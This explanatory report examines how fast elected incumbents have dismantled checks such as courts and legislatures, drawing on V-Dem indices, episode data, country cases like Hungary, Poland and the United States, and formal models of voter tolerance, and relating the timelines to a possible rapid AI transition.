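# How quickly institutions can be captured during a rapid AI transition

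## What is institutional capture, and how is its speed measured?

In institutional capture, a leader gains control of a body that should check the leader, while the body keeps its name and formal role. A check is any body or rule that can stop, delay, expose or punish what the head of government does. Examples include constitutional courts, audit offices, election commissions and public broadcasters. A captured court still hears cases and issues judgments, but it no longer rules against the incumbent (the leader or party that holds executive power). Since the turn of the century, elected governments in countries including Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela have weakened their checks in this way.

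Democracies used to end more abruptly. In a military coup, soldiers remove the government by force or the threat of it. A self-coup is just as sudden and illegal, but the person who carries it out already holds office. President Kais Saïed of Tunisia, for example, suspended parliament in July 2021 and went on to rule by decree. Unlike these events, capture seldom has a clear date. *Keeping the Democratic Façade* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2018) describes how coups have grown rare while a slower method has spread. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo named this method executive aggrandizement: an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power step by step, largely through legal means. Part of the explanation is that open defiance provokes stronger opposition. When President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to accept defeat in the 2016 election, neighbouring states intervened militarily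 and he went into exile. A government that pressures a media regulator gives its opponents much less to rally against.

Capture is hard to distinguish from ordinary partisan appointment. Every government fills posts with people who share its outlook, and most constitutions allow this. The difference is whether the body can still act against the people who appointed its members. Donald Trump appointed three of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court, yet in early 2026 the court ruled against his tariffs. Trump then imposed a new 10% tariff under a different legal provision (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). So the court was not captured, though an incumbent who can get around its rulings has less to fear from it.

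The tariff ruling is a case of horizontal accountability, in which other state bodies control the executive. Vertical accountability is control by voters. In Mauritius's 2024 general election, for example, voters removed a government that had censored the media and tapped phones. The media and civil society exercise diagonal accountability by exposing what a government does and putting pressure on it. In Sri Lanka, mass protests during an economic crisis preceded President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's resignation in 2022. The three kinds depend on one another, because voters cannot punish abuses that go unreported and an election has little effect if no court will enforce its result.

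### What a rapid AI transition is

A rapid AI transition is a period of a few years in which AI comes to do most of the skilled work people now do. Whether one will happen is uncertain, but some measures of AI progress are rising at about that pace. According to figures from the non-profit METR, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions where someone had to choose the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Neither figure measures how much skilled work AI has taken over.

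The length of such a period matters because many checks on power follow fixed schedules or take a long time. US House members face voters every two years and presidents every four, while many parliaments sit for up to five. Committees need time to call witnesses, and a contested case can take years to reach a country's highest court. If a transition lasted three years, a country with five-year terms might hold no national election during it, and a lawsuit filed in the first month might not produce a final ruling until the disputed practice had become routine. Over fifteen years, the same checks would each operate several times. AI may help judges and auditors work faster, but it does not bring election dates forward. Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow frontier AI development, partly "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up", as quoted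 in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

### From expert ratings to a score

Comparing a few years of AI progress with the historical record requires knowing how long capture has taken in the past. Much of the cross-country evidence comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores nearly every country each year. Some of its questions have factual answers that anyone can look up. V-Dem's own example is whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive. Judging how far the legislature actually does so takes someone who knows the country.

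For questions of judgment, V-Dem aims for at least five experts per country and topic, at least three of them nationals or permanent residents. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes how their answers are combined. Each expert picks a category, often on a scale from 0 to 4, and states how confident they are. Because two experts may agree on the facts but mean different things by "somewhat", V-Dem uses a statistical model from educational testing rather than simply averaging the answers. The model treats every rating as an imperfect measurement of an underlying quantity. It estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is from patterns of agreement and disagreement, and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. To make scales comparable across countries, V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country and invites all of them to rate short descriptions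 of invented cases, so that people who know different countries judge identical facts. The model produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

V-Dem then combines these estimates into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has five components: elected officials (O), suffrage (S), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A) and freedom of expression (E).

EDI = ½ × (O × S × C × A × E) + ½ × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + E/4)

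One very weak component makes the whole multiplied half low, but in the averaged half, strength in another component can make up for it. V-Dem saw good arguments for both approaches and gave the two halves equal weight.

The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) adds limits on the executive. Write P for the EDI, and L for a component that covers constraints by the courts, constraints by the legislature, and civil liberties with equality before the law:

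LDI = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect L would score 0.5.

Suppose a country has an EDI of 0.85, and L falls from 0.9 to 0.6 because the incumbent has taken over the courts and parliament has stopped questioning officials. The LDI drops from 0.77 to 0.58, but if nothing else changes, the EDI stays at 0.85 because it has no component for courts or legislative oversight. V-Dem's measure of impartial public administration is also part of L. V-Dem uses the EDI to decide when a period of decline begins and ends, so a fall in L alone would not mark the start of one.

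### When an episode starts and ends

An autocratization episode is a period of sustained, substantial decline in a country's democracy score. The Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) data, which Maerz, Edgell and colleagues (2024), in *Episodes of regime transformation*, present, contain 680 episodes from 1900 to 2019, counting moves towards democracy as well as away from it. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, give the exact rules for a decline:

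- The episode starts in the first year in which the EDI falls by at least 0.01, as long as the decline continues and eventually adds up to at least 0.10.
- It ends in the last year with a fall of at least 0.01 before the decline stops. The decline counts as stopped if the EDI rises by 0.03 or more in one year, if it rises by 0.10 or more gradually over five years, or if five years pass without another fall of 0.01. A transition from autocracy to democracy also closes the episode.
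- If the data run out before any of this happens, the episode has no end date. Statisticians call it censored.

The 2025 documentation for *get_eps*, the V-Dem software function that finds the episodes, still lists the same thresholds as defaults, though Nord and colleagues mention small adjustments to the method in the 2026 release. The tolerance is five years because most countries hold elections about that often.

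Here is an invented country.

| Year | EDI | Change | Effect under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | – | Last year before the decline |
| 2 | 0.78 | −0.02 | Possible start |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.03 | Total fall 0.05, not yet an episode |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.00 | Pause within the five-year tolerance |
| 5 | 0.69 | −0.06 | Total fall 0.11: an episode, back-dated to year 2 |
| 6 | 0.65 | −0.04 | Total fall 0.15 |
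| 7 | 0.66 | +0.01 | Rise too small to end the episode |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.00 | No change; episode still open |
| 9 | 0.70 | +0.04 | Rise above 0.03: the episode closes, with year 6 as its end |

The episode runs from year 2 to year 6, with an average fall of 0.03 a year over those five years, but two-thirds of the fall came in years 5 and 6. An analyst in year 4 would not have found an episode, and one in year 8 would have listed the country as still declining, two years after the decline stopped.

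If the score had recovered in year 4 instead, with only 0.05 lost, the country would not be in the data. The high threshold usefully excludes random variation in the ratings, but it also excludes attempts at capture that failed early. Speed figures from these data therefore describe only attempts that progressed far enough to meet the threshold. Researchers can change the thresholds using an app that redraws the episodes under other settings, which is linked from the software page for V-Dem's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)*.

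The choice of the EDI matters more for this report. If an incumbent took over the courts and the civil service first, the recorded episode would start only once the press, civil society or the conduct of elections had visibly suffered, so it would be shorter than the actual capture.

Democratic breakdown is the point at which a country no longer qualifies as a democracy. V-Dem sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies (those without multiparty elections for the executive). A democracy counts as having broken down if it becomes a closed autocracy, or if it becomes an electoral autocracy and either holds a national election while it is one or remains one for five years. Researchers may therefore have to wait years to confirm a breakdown.

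### What distorts the speed figures

V-Dem's experts re-rate election-specific indicators only in years with an election. Between elections those scores stay the same, whatever the incumbent does to the election commission's rules or to opposition candidates. This can make a decline look too slow at first and then too sudden. For example, a country with perfect scores for suffrage and elected officials and 0.9 on the other three components has an Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) of 0.83. If freedom of expression and clean elections both drop to 0.7, the EDI should fall to 0.63. If the whole clean elections score were updated only in election years, the EDI would at first fall only to 0.72, and the remaining drop of 0.09 would appear in the next election year.

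Ongoing episodes also make speed hard to measure. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries in the middle of one at the end of 2025. Averaging only finished episodes leaves out the long ones that are still running, and treating a running episode as if it had stopped today understates its length. Both make capture look faster than it has been. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive when a trial closes, is the right method here too. An episode counts as finished when the score stops falling, even if, as in Russia and Turkey, it stopped because a stable autocracy was in place.

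V-Dem's counts of declining countries are least certain for the newest years, because it back-dates an episode once the total decline passes 0.10. The count for a recent year can therefore rise later, as the count for 2021 did. V-Dem also recalculates the whole series with every annual release, so a figure from an older report may not match the current one.

Yearly data are too coarse to measure changes that take weeks. When a change has a specific date, V-Dem's yearly files average the scores from before and after it, weighted by the number of days each applied. A score that drops from 0.80 to 0.60 on 1 October therefore appears as about 0.75 for that year and 0.60 for the next, so a one-day drop looks like a two-year decline. Tunisia may be an example. V-Dem's list of the largest one-year drops has Tunisia under 2022, although President Saïed moved against parliament in July 2021. Averaging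 is probably only part of the reason, since he also dissolved parliament and replaced the constitution in 2022.

V-Dem publishes a version of its data by date, which helps somewhat. Event data, which list what a government did and when, are better suited to studying a single institution. For example, a dated list of laws, dismissals and appointments is more useful than any index for measuring how fast a particular court was captured. The academic network Democratic Erosion (2025) notes in *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* that event data can track erosion and resistance in finer detail, but are hard to combine into comparisons between countries.

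### Do expert ratings overstate the decline?

All of this assumes that the experts' judgments follow events, which Little and Meng (2024) doubt in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. Using indicators that need little judgment, such as how incumbents perform in elections, they found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade, although expert-based indices showed one. The experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they read the same alarming news as everyone else, or leaders may have moved to subtler methods that simple counts miss. Little and Meng cannot rule out the second explanation, but they argue that existing evidence does not justify believing it.

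An expert who becomes harsher over time distorts measurements of speed by creating an apparent decline where there was none or steepening a real one. Constant harshness is less of a problem because it lowers every year's score by about the same amount, which preserves the differences between years.

Gorokhovskaia (2024), research director of Freedom House, a US organisation that publishes its own yearly ratings, replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that the two sides were measuring different things, since Freedom House rates civil liberties as well as political competition. V-Dem's researchers disputed the charge of drift and compared older releases of their data with a newer one to check whether experts kept revising their scores downwards. They also objected that Little and Meng's index has many missing values and gives odd results for individual countries.

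*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) responds to the objection by using observable indicators to predict scores on the established indices. The predicted scores do show backsliding, but it begins later and is milder than some of the original indices suggest, with at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. This supports Little and Meng's argument, but one would also expect a later start if the experts were right. An incumbent who takes over the election commission in year one may not need its help until the vote in year four, and election results will not reflect the takeover before then. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, treats the dispute as one about the meaning of "objective" and distinguishes three aspects of objectivity. An indicator can be free of coder bias and still be a poor measure of what one wants to know.

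The dispute is also limited to the world average. Little and Meng (2024) write in their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that all sides agree backsliding and breakdown are happening "in at least some countries". A study of how fast capture happened in Hungary or Turkey needs roughly accurate yearly scores for those countries, but it does not need the world average to be falling.

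According to Nord and colleagues, the LDI score of the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, with 0.18 of that drop in 2025 alone. They find only six larger one-year drops anywhere since 2000, five during military coups and one in Tunisia. Little and Meng, writing before these scores existed, worried that many expert coders and commentators live in the United States, a concern that applies to this score more than to any other. Coppedge and colleagues themselves report that experts judge their own country more harshly than outsiders do. Whether experts were rating their own country was the only personal characteristic that consistently correlated with their ratings. The fall also came almost entirely from questions that require judgment. The rating for congressional oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 to 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the election components barely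 moved.

V-Dem's model partly addresses this objection by adjusting for differences in strictness between experts on different countries. Steady harshness also could not explain a sudden drop unless the experts' standards changed between 2024 and 2025. That is possible in an alarming year, and the invented test cases do not fully guard against it because experts may skip them.

Some of the evidence does not depend on anyone's standards. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders in 2025, against 49 laws passed by Congress. They also report that independent inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, were dismissed from at least 17 agencies. They cite other observers who reached similar or gloomier conclusions, including the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky, who calls the American regime some type of authoritarianism, while V-Dem still classes the country as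 an electoral democracy. However, V-Dem chose these sources to support its own findings, so they are not a neutral sample, and no formula converts a number of dismissals into points on an index.

There is good evidence that checks on the US executive weakened in 2025. The comparison with coups is much less certain, because it depends on how roughly five raters per topic used their rating scales in a single year. The frozen election scores add further uncertainty. After the November 2026 midterms, V-Dem's experts can rate American elections afresh for the first time since 2024, and the new ratings could move the score in either direction.

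## How long have incumbents taken to dismantle checks?

Most serious declines in democracies since 1900 have lasted five years or less, but that count includes military coups. Elected incumbents who relied on laws and appointments have usually taken longer. Under a few of them, the country stopped qualifying as a democracy only about three years after they took office. Others took more than a decade to reach that point, and many lost power first.

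### Short and long declines

In *Disruption or Erosion*, Walz (2023) used the Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) data to identify 94 declines since 1900 that began in democracies. Walz classifies the 69 that lasted five years or less as disruption and the 25 that lasted longer as erosion.

Walz chose the five-year line by testing every cut-off from one year to ten and measuring how much the rate of decline varied within the short group and within the long group. The rate varied a lot at every cut-off, but least at five years. The line also has a political rationale, since most democracies hold a national election at least every five years. A leader who breaks the rules openly has to finish before the next election, while a more patient leader has to keep winning elections and so has reason not to alarm anyone. This is plausible, but Walz assumes without direct evidence that leaders calculate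 this way. Walz describes the line only as a first anchor, and a six-year decline may not be fundamentally different from a four-year one.

The 94 episodes include declines from every cause, including coups. When soldiers overthrow an elected government, the democracy score collapses within a year or two, so coups count as short episodes. Walz does not report how many of the 69 short episodes were coups. The share of elected incumbents who finished within five years may therefore differ from the 73% of all episodes that were short.

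Long declines were unusual before 1989 and became more common afterwards, as one would expect if executive aggrandizement was spreading. However, more than half of the short declines that ended in a change of regime also came after 1989. Walz concludes that declines have become more varied, and that slow ones have not replaced fast ones. Lührmann and Lindberg, writing in Aydın-Düzgit, Daly and colleagues (2019), *Post–Cold War Democratic Declines*, emphasize the change more. They attribute more than two-thirds of the episodes since 1994 to elected incumbents and find that the median loss on the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has been less than half what it was before. Their count includes countries that were already autocracies when the decline began.

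Walz also sorted the finished episodes by outcome:

| Length of decline | Ended in a change of regime | Ended without one |
|---|---|---|
| Five years or less | 64 | 2 |
| More than five years | 11 | 4 |

These add up to 81, but elsewhere in the same text Walz counts 79 finished episodes (73 with regime change and 6 without), plus 15 still running. The two extra episodes must be in the column for regime change. Readers who need exact subtotals would have to check them against a published version of the study or recount them from the ERT data.

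Nearly all the short declines ended in a change of regime, compared with about three-quarters of the long ones. But coups raise the success rate of the short group, and the ERT data leave out attempts that failed early, so the difference doesn't show that moving fast works. Only two of the recorded short declines stopped before a change of regime, in Lesotho (2015–2017) and Moldova (2013–2017), and quick failures are almost certainly more common than that. The lengths of the long declines are uncertain because, if the table is right, about ten of the 25 were still under way when Walz counted them.

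### Takeovers and self-coups

Another approach is to count what leaders did instead of measuring how far a score fell, which excludes military coups. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, combined 11 existing datasets with their own research and listed 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. They define a takeover as an expansion of power by a leader already in office, for example by closing parliament or evading a term limit. The leaders averaged 1.8 takeovers each, so many of them expanded their power more than once.

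For each takeover, Baturo and Tolstrup estimate when it began, how long the leader had been in office by then, and how long the takeover lasted. Separating these measures is useful because a leader may govern normally for years and then dismantle checks quickly. Counting only from the first day in office would make that takeover look slow.

An average over all 495 takeovers would still be a poor guide to elected incumbents, because the list also covers dictators who made their rule more personal. Baturo and Tolstrup give Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Xi Jinping in China as recent examples of takeovers. Including both kinds of leader makes sense because a long takeover can turn a democracy into an autocracy, as it did in Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. But a ruler who never faced an independent court or a competitive election has less to dismantle. A researcher estimating how long capture takes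 in a democracy would first have to exclude the takeovers that didn't begin in one.

Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counted the sudden and illegal cases separately and found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, about two a year worldwide. Another 90 possible cases, 38% of all those considered, did not fully meet the criteria, so a slightly looser or stricter definition would change the total a good deal. Researchers had not previously agreed even on where and when self-coups had happened.

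These data show that leaders in office have often tried to take extra power suddenly, but they cannot show how quickly incumbents usually move, because speed is part of the definition of a self-coup. The count also doesn't measure how often self-coups succeed, which would require following each attempt to see whether the leader kept the extra power. Goldsmith notes that self-coups overlap with incumbent takeovers, so adding the 147 to Baturo and Tolstrup's 495 would count some events twice.

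### The pace in six countries

Nord and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of individual countries. They asked how long other well-known incumbents took to bring about a decline as large as the recent American one, a loss of 0.22 on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) between 2023 and 2025. The rates below are derived from their figures.

| Country | Time taken to lose about 0.22 | Loss per year over that time | Total loss by 2025 | Average loss per year to 2025 |
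|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 years | 0.11 | 0.22 since 2023 | 0.11 |
| Hungary | over 4 years | about 0.05 | 0.45 since 2009 | 0.03 |
| Serbia | 8 years | 0.03 | 0.31 since 2009 | 0.02 |
| India | about 10 years | 0.02 | 0.31 since 2008 | 0.02 |
| Türkiye | about 10 years | 0.02 | – | – |

The American score fell about twice as fast as Hungary's did at the start, and four or five times as fast as those of Serbia, India and Türkiye. The two-year average understates the pace under Trump because it includes 2024, before he returned to office, when the score fell by only 0.04.

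The sixth country is El Salvador, where Nayib Bukele became president in 2019. Nord and colleagues give no figure for its fall between 2019 and 2021, but they write that almost nothing except military coups compares with it. El Salvador had lost 0.375 in total by 2025, which would be 0.125 a year if all of it had come in the first three years. Some of it probably came later, since Bukele declared a state of emergency in 2022 and the legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025. The pace in those first three years was therefore probably close to the American average or below it. Their table can't be used for a better estimate because its start years for El Salvador and nine other countries match, row for row, those given for ten different countries in the previous table, which looks like a copying error.

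Nearly half of Hungary's 0.45 decline came in the first four years and a little more, and the rest took almost twelve more years, at about 0.02 a year. The declines in Serbia and India also slowed. So it would be wrong to project an incumbent's pace in the first two years forward for ten. Comparing America's first two years with Hungary's sixteen-year average would also be misleading, which is why Nord and colleagues lined the countries up by years since the decline began.

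That method also has a drawback, because a decline may begin long before or after a leader takes office. Nord and colleagues write that the decline took Narendra Modi about a decade, but they date its start in India to 2009 and Modi became prime minister in 2014, so part of that decade belongs to an earlier government. In Türkiye, the decline probably began after Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party came to power in 2002, because the party spent its first years on reforms aimed at joining the European Union, as Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues describe. Counting from 2002 would make the Turkish decline look even slower.

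Some newer declines have also been faster than Hungary's. Argentina lost 0.17 in the two years after 2023, or 0.09 a year, and Slovakia lost 0.19 in the three years after 2022, or 0.06 a year. Mexico and Greece have lost an average of about 0.03 a year since 2019. These examples come from a list of the ten largest declines still in progress. Only steep declines can make that list within two or three years, so the examples do not show that declines in general have accelerated, but they make the American case look less isolated.

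Another measure is the number of years between an incumbent's arrival and the year V-Dem stopped classing the country as a democracy. This took three years in Benin under Patrice Talon, elected in 2016, and three in India under Modi, though India's score was already falling when he arrived. It took six years in Mexico after Andrés Manuel López Obrador's election in 2018, eight in Hungary under Orbán and thirteen in Bolivia under Evo Morales. A three-year AI transition would be long enough for what happened in Benin, but less than half as long as the process took in Hungary.

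The order of countries is different here because a democracy that starts out fragile can fall below the line after a much smaller decline than a strong one. Serbia stopped qualifying as a democracy in 2014, well before its score had fallen by 0.22, while the United States has fallen that far and still qualifies.

### Speed and severity

*U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Carrier and Carothers, 2025) also found the American decline unusually fast. It compared Trump's first seven months back in office with backsliding in Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Türkiye, working mainly from a record of what governments did. The similar result from a different method is reassuring, though the findings are not fully independent of V-Dem's, since V-Dem's experts were watching the same events.

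Hungary and Poland came closest to the pace of Trump's second term. Orbán's party, Fidesz, took office in May 2010. By the end of the year it had changed the constitution, filled key agencies with loyalists and passed new restrictions on the media. In Poland, the Law and Justice party (PiS) moved against the judiciary, the public media and the civil service within a year of winning the October 2015 election. Carrier and Carothers judge that Trump moved faster than either. In the first week of his second term, he issued orders and statements aimed at the executive branch, other branches of government and civil society. Orbán took about a year to gain a similar degree of control over government staff.

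Elsewhere the process was slower or less even. Erdoğan's government gained more control over the courts through a referendum in 2010 and created a very powerful presidency through another in 2017. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa became president in 2007 facing a hostile legislature. He quickly called an assembly to write a new constitution, and the assembly suspended the legislature and took over its powers. Correa then spent much of the next decade weakening other checks one at a time. An average for the whole period would hide how much faster he moved at the start.

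Experts disagree on how quickly Hungary's government dismantled checks. Tsveta Petrova, a political scientist who contributed to the discussion in Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues, argues that Poland's PiS achieved in two years what took Hungary's Fidesz close to six. Carrier and Carothers class both governments as fast starters. These accounts are compatible if Carrier and Carothers are measuring how much Fidesz had begun by December 2010, and Petrova is measuring how long it took to carry out reforms on the scale of Poland's. The second measure is more relevant to estimating how quickly checks can fail, because a government can begin many changes in a few months and still need years to make them effective.

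Speed is also different from severity, which Carrier and Carothers define as how deeply a government has built its changes into law and how much repression it uses. They found the American decline less severe than most of the other seven. Trump relied mainly on executive orders, dismissals, emergency powers and threats to withhold money, while the governments of Hungary, Poland, Ecuador, El Salvador and Türkiye changed laws or constitutions to weaken their courts. Trump's treatment of judges most resembles that of Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil, who attacked the Supreme Court verbally but never altered its structure. Trump's administration has gone further, however, by disobeying court orders.

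Trump had less opportunity to change the law than Fidesz, which won 68% of the seats in the Hungarian parliament, enough to amend the constitution without help. The Republicans had slim majorities in both houses of Congress, the Senate's filibuster rule lets a minority block most legislation, and amending the US Constitution is extremely hard. Repression was also more limited than in Türkiye, where the authorities arrested more than 700 people between 2007 and 2012 on fabricated charges of plotting a coup.

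The LDI does not capture this difference well. V-Dem's experts rate how far a legislature oversees the executive in practice, so a Congress that chooses not to use its powers can score as badly as one that has lost them, even though the first could start using them after the next election. Carrier and Carothers think the lack of legal change may leave more room for recovery, but they warn that each time a president gets around Congress, the precedent makes it easier to do so again. A large drop in the score over two years is good evidence that checks have stopped working, but weaker evidence that the change will last.

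Their comparison dates from August 2025, and they called their findings on severity provisional. Several of the other leaders turned to harsher methods only after years in power. In El Salvador, the mass imprisonment under Bukele's state of emergency began in his third year as president, and Erdoğan had been in government for well over a decade before the 2017 referendum.

### Attempts that stalled

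V-Dem's comparison covers countries chosen as prominent examples of decline, and many democracies never decline that far. *How democracies prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) distinguishes democracies that avoid a serious decline altogether from those that stop one before they break down. It finds that democracies have been good at avoiding declines since 1900, though considerably less so since the end of the Cold War.

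In Poland, the decline stopped before democracy broke down. PiS moved quickly after 2015 and governed for eight years, as long as Orbán needed to turn Hungary into an electoral autocracy. Poland remained a democracy throughout, and PiS lost power after the 2023 election. An observer in 2017 who knew only the pace of change in the two countries might well have expected Poland to break down first. Nord and colleagues list four more countries where a decline recently reversed before democracy broke down: Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala and Lesotho. Guyana and Mongolia have simply stopped declining and remain borderline democracies, and in Greece the deterioration seems to have paused for two years.

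Few leaders have removed every realistic way they could be defeated. According to a 2026 online article in the Journal of Democracy, only two of the backsliding leaders it covers, the presidents of Nicaragua and Venezuela, turned their countries into consolidated authoritarian systems. Six leaders, in Hungary, Poland, Brazil, the United States, Botswana and Zambia, lost when they ran for re-election. The leaders in the article still spent nine years in office on average, enough time to do lasting damage.

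Older figures from Lührmann and Lindberg, in the collection by Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues, look much worse: 60 of 75 democracies that went into decline became autocracies. They also count 75 episodes of decline in total since 1994, but only 47 of those were in democracies, so the 60 breakdowns must come from a longer period. Like Walz's figures, theirs include coups, but they use a lower bar, because a country can count as an autocracy while its voters can still remove the government. The two findings are therefore compatible. Declines large enough to enter the data have usually ended in some form of autocracy, but elected incumbents have rarely made themselves impossible to vote out.

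Studying only the leaders who succeeded would make capture look faster than it is. Suppose ten incumbents try to capture their countries' checks. Three succeed, after three, four and five years, and the other seven lose an election after four years, before finishing. The ten spent a total of 40 years in office before succeeding or losing, and completed three captures, or about one for every 13 years of government. The three successes alone took an average of four years, which could mislead a reader into thinking that most incumbents could finish in a single term.

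The 13-year figure is also flawed because it assumes that the seven losers would have succeeded at the same rate as the winners had they stayed in office. A leader with weak support is likely to move more slowly and also more likely to lose. Statisticians call an event such as electoral defeat a competing risk because it prevents the outcome they are studying. The usual solution is to report both the share of incumbents who had completed a capture and the share who had lost office at each point in time. In this example, those shares were 30% and 70% after five years.

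Selection bias can also make capture look slower than it is. The best-known cases of gradual erosion are famous partly because their leaders lasted so long. Orbán governed for 16 years, and Erdoğan's party came to power in 2002. Leaders who keep winning elections have time to wait, so a sample of them will include few who had to act quickly.

Sudden attempts that fail are another gap. A study limited to successful power grabs would leave out South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's failed attempt to impose martial law in 2024. Such a study could show how quickly power grabs succeed, but not how often. Judging whether an incumbent could capture a country's checks in two or three years requires both figures.

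The result also depends on how a researcher defines capture. V-Dem classifies Hungary as an electoral autocracy from 2018, eight years after Orbán took office. But if capture means that voters can no longer change the government, Orbán had not completed it after 16 years, because voters removed him in April 2026. Taipei Times (2026) soon discussed how radical the new government would have to be to repair the country's democracy.

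## Why do some incumbents move fast and others slowly?

Walz's point about election timing implies that incumbents choose between two risks. If they move slowly, their changes can pass for ordinary reform, but they may lose office before finishing. Moving fast alerts judges, opposition parties and voters all at once.

Whether an incumbent does better to move fast or slowly can depend on their chances of re-election. Suppose the slow method always works but takes so long that the incumbent must first win two more elections, while the fast method has a 40% chance of success. An incumbent with a 90% chance of winning each election would succeed 81% of the time with the slow method, so waiting is better. If the chance of winning each election were only 50%, the slow method would succeed 25% of the time, and the fast method would be better. The two methods are equally likely to succeed when the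 chance of winning each election is about 63%. If AI did much of the legal and administrative work and raised the fast method's chance of success to 60%, that threshold would rise to about 77%, and more incumbents would have reason to hurry. Real incumbents don't know these odds, and the calculation leaves out the consequences of failure, which are usually worse for someone who openly broke the law than for someone who lost an election.

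### Why small steps are hard to resist

*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021), a study of sixteen countries, concludes that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions. People who object to one law may not agree that democracy is in danger. According to *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026), defenders of democracy often disagree about how urgent the threat is and how to counter it.

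Raising the alarm early can also backfire. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews formal models, including one by Miller in which citizens cannot see whether the government is trying to entrench itself. They depend on warnings from an opposition leader, who has better information but also has a motive to raise false alarms, since the leader would take office if citizens overthrew the government. When citizens are more ready to mobilize, the opposition leader raises more false alarms. The government then expects trouble whatever it does, so it has less reason to hold back.

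Legislators and judges may also let a step pass because they would want the incumbent to have more power in an emergency. In a model by Howell and co-authors, legislators and judges who disagree with the incumbent in normal times accept a modest increase in power for this reason. When the incumbent later asks for more, refusing leaves the first increase in place rather than restoring the original limits.

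### A model of how far an incumbent can go

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models how much institutional change voters will accept from an incumbent whose intentions they cannot see. Grillo and colleagues summarize the model in a form simple enough to solve by hand.

The model has two players, an incumbent and a group of voters who act as a single player. The incumbent may be an ideologue, who wants an ambitious policy, or a closet autocrat, who wants the same policy but also values power for its own sake. Only the incumbent knows which. Voters think there is a probability α that the incumbent is an autocrat.

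1. The incumbent makes an institutional reform of size r, between 0 and 1. This might be a change in how judges are appointed. A larger reform removes more obstacles, so the incumbent can carry out any policy from 0 up to r.
2. Voters see r and decide whether to keep the incumbent.
3. If they keep the incumbent, the policy will be r, because both types want to go as far as they can. If not, a challenger takes over and policy stays at 0.

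Voters have a preferred policy, b. They lose (policy − b)², plus a further r² if the incumbent they keep is an autocrat. When both types choose the same reform, its size tells voters nothing about the incumbent's type, so α does not change. Keeping the incumbent then costs voters (r − b)² + αr² on average, and replacing the incumbent costs b². They keep the incumbent as long as

r ≤ 2b / (1 + α)

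| Chance that the incumbent is an autocrat (α) | Largest reform accepted if voters want modest change (b = 0.3) | Largest reform accepted if voters want major change (b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 (the maximum) |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When b = 0.3 and α = 0.2, both types of incumbent choose a reform of 0.5, the largest they can choose without being replaced. Voters lose 0.09 on average whether they keep or replace the incumbent, but their loss is 0.29 if they keep one who turns out to be an autocrat. Voters who dislike autocracy can therefore still choose to keep an incumbent who is an autocrat.

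The step stays small because the model assumes voters can still remove the incumbent after seeing the reform. An incumbent whose first reform rigged the election would not face this limit. Uncertainty about the incumbent's intentions makes the step larger, because voters who knew they had an autocrat would accept nothing above 0.3. The incumbent makes only one reform in this version, so the model explains restraint at a given moment but not a series of steps. To explain a series, a model needs each step to change the starting point for the next, as in Howell's model.

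Chiopris and Nalepa tested the same theory in a survey experiment around Poland's 2019 elections, reported in *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (2024). The results supported the theory's predictions about voters. When people were unsure what incumbents intended, those with less exposure to democratic rule were more likely to re-elect incumbents who made sweeping changes. Neither experiment shows that governments set their pace with voters' reactions in mind.

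Some incumbents who appear to be moving slowly may have no long-term plan. In Grillo and Prato's *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, voters judge an incumbent partly against what they expected. Suppose a voter is indifferent to an incumbent who respects democratic norms. If the incumbent challenges those norms, the voter loses 1 if the incumbent goes all the way and 0.4 if the incumbent partially retreats. If both seem equally likely, the voter expects to lose 0.7, so a retreat brings relief worth 0.3. If relief counts double, the voter's overall assessment after a retreat is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, which is higher than the 0 it would have been if the incumbent had never challenged the norms.

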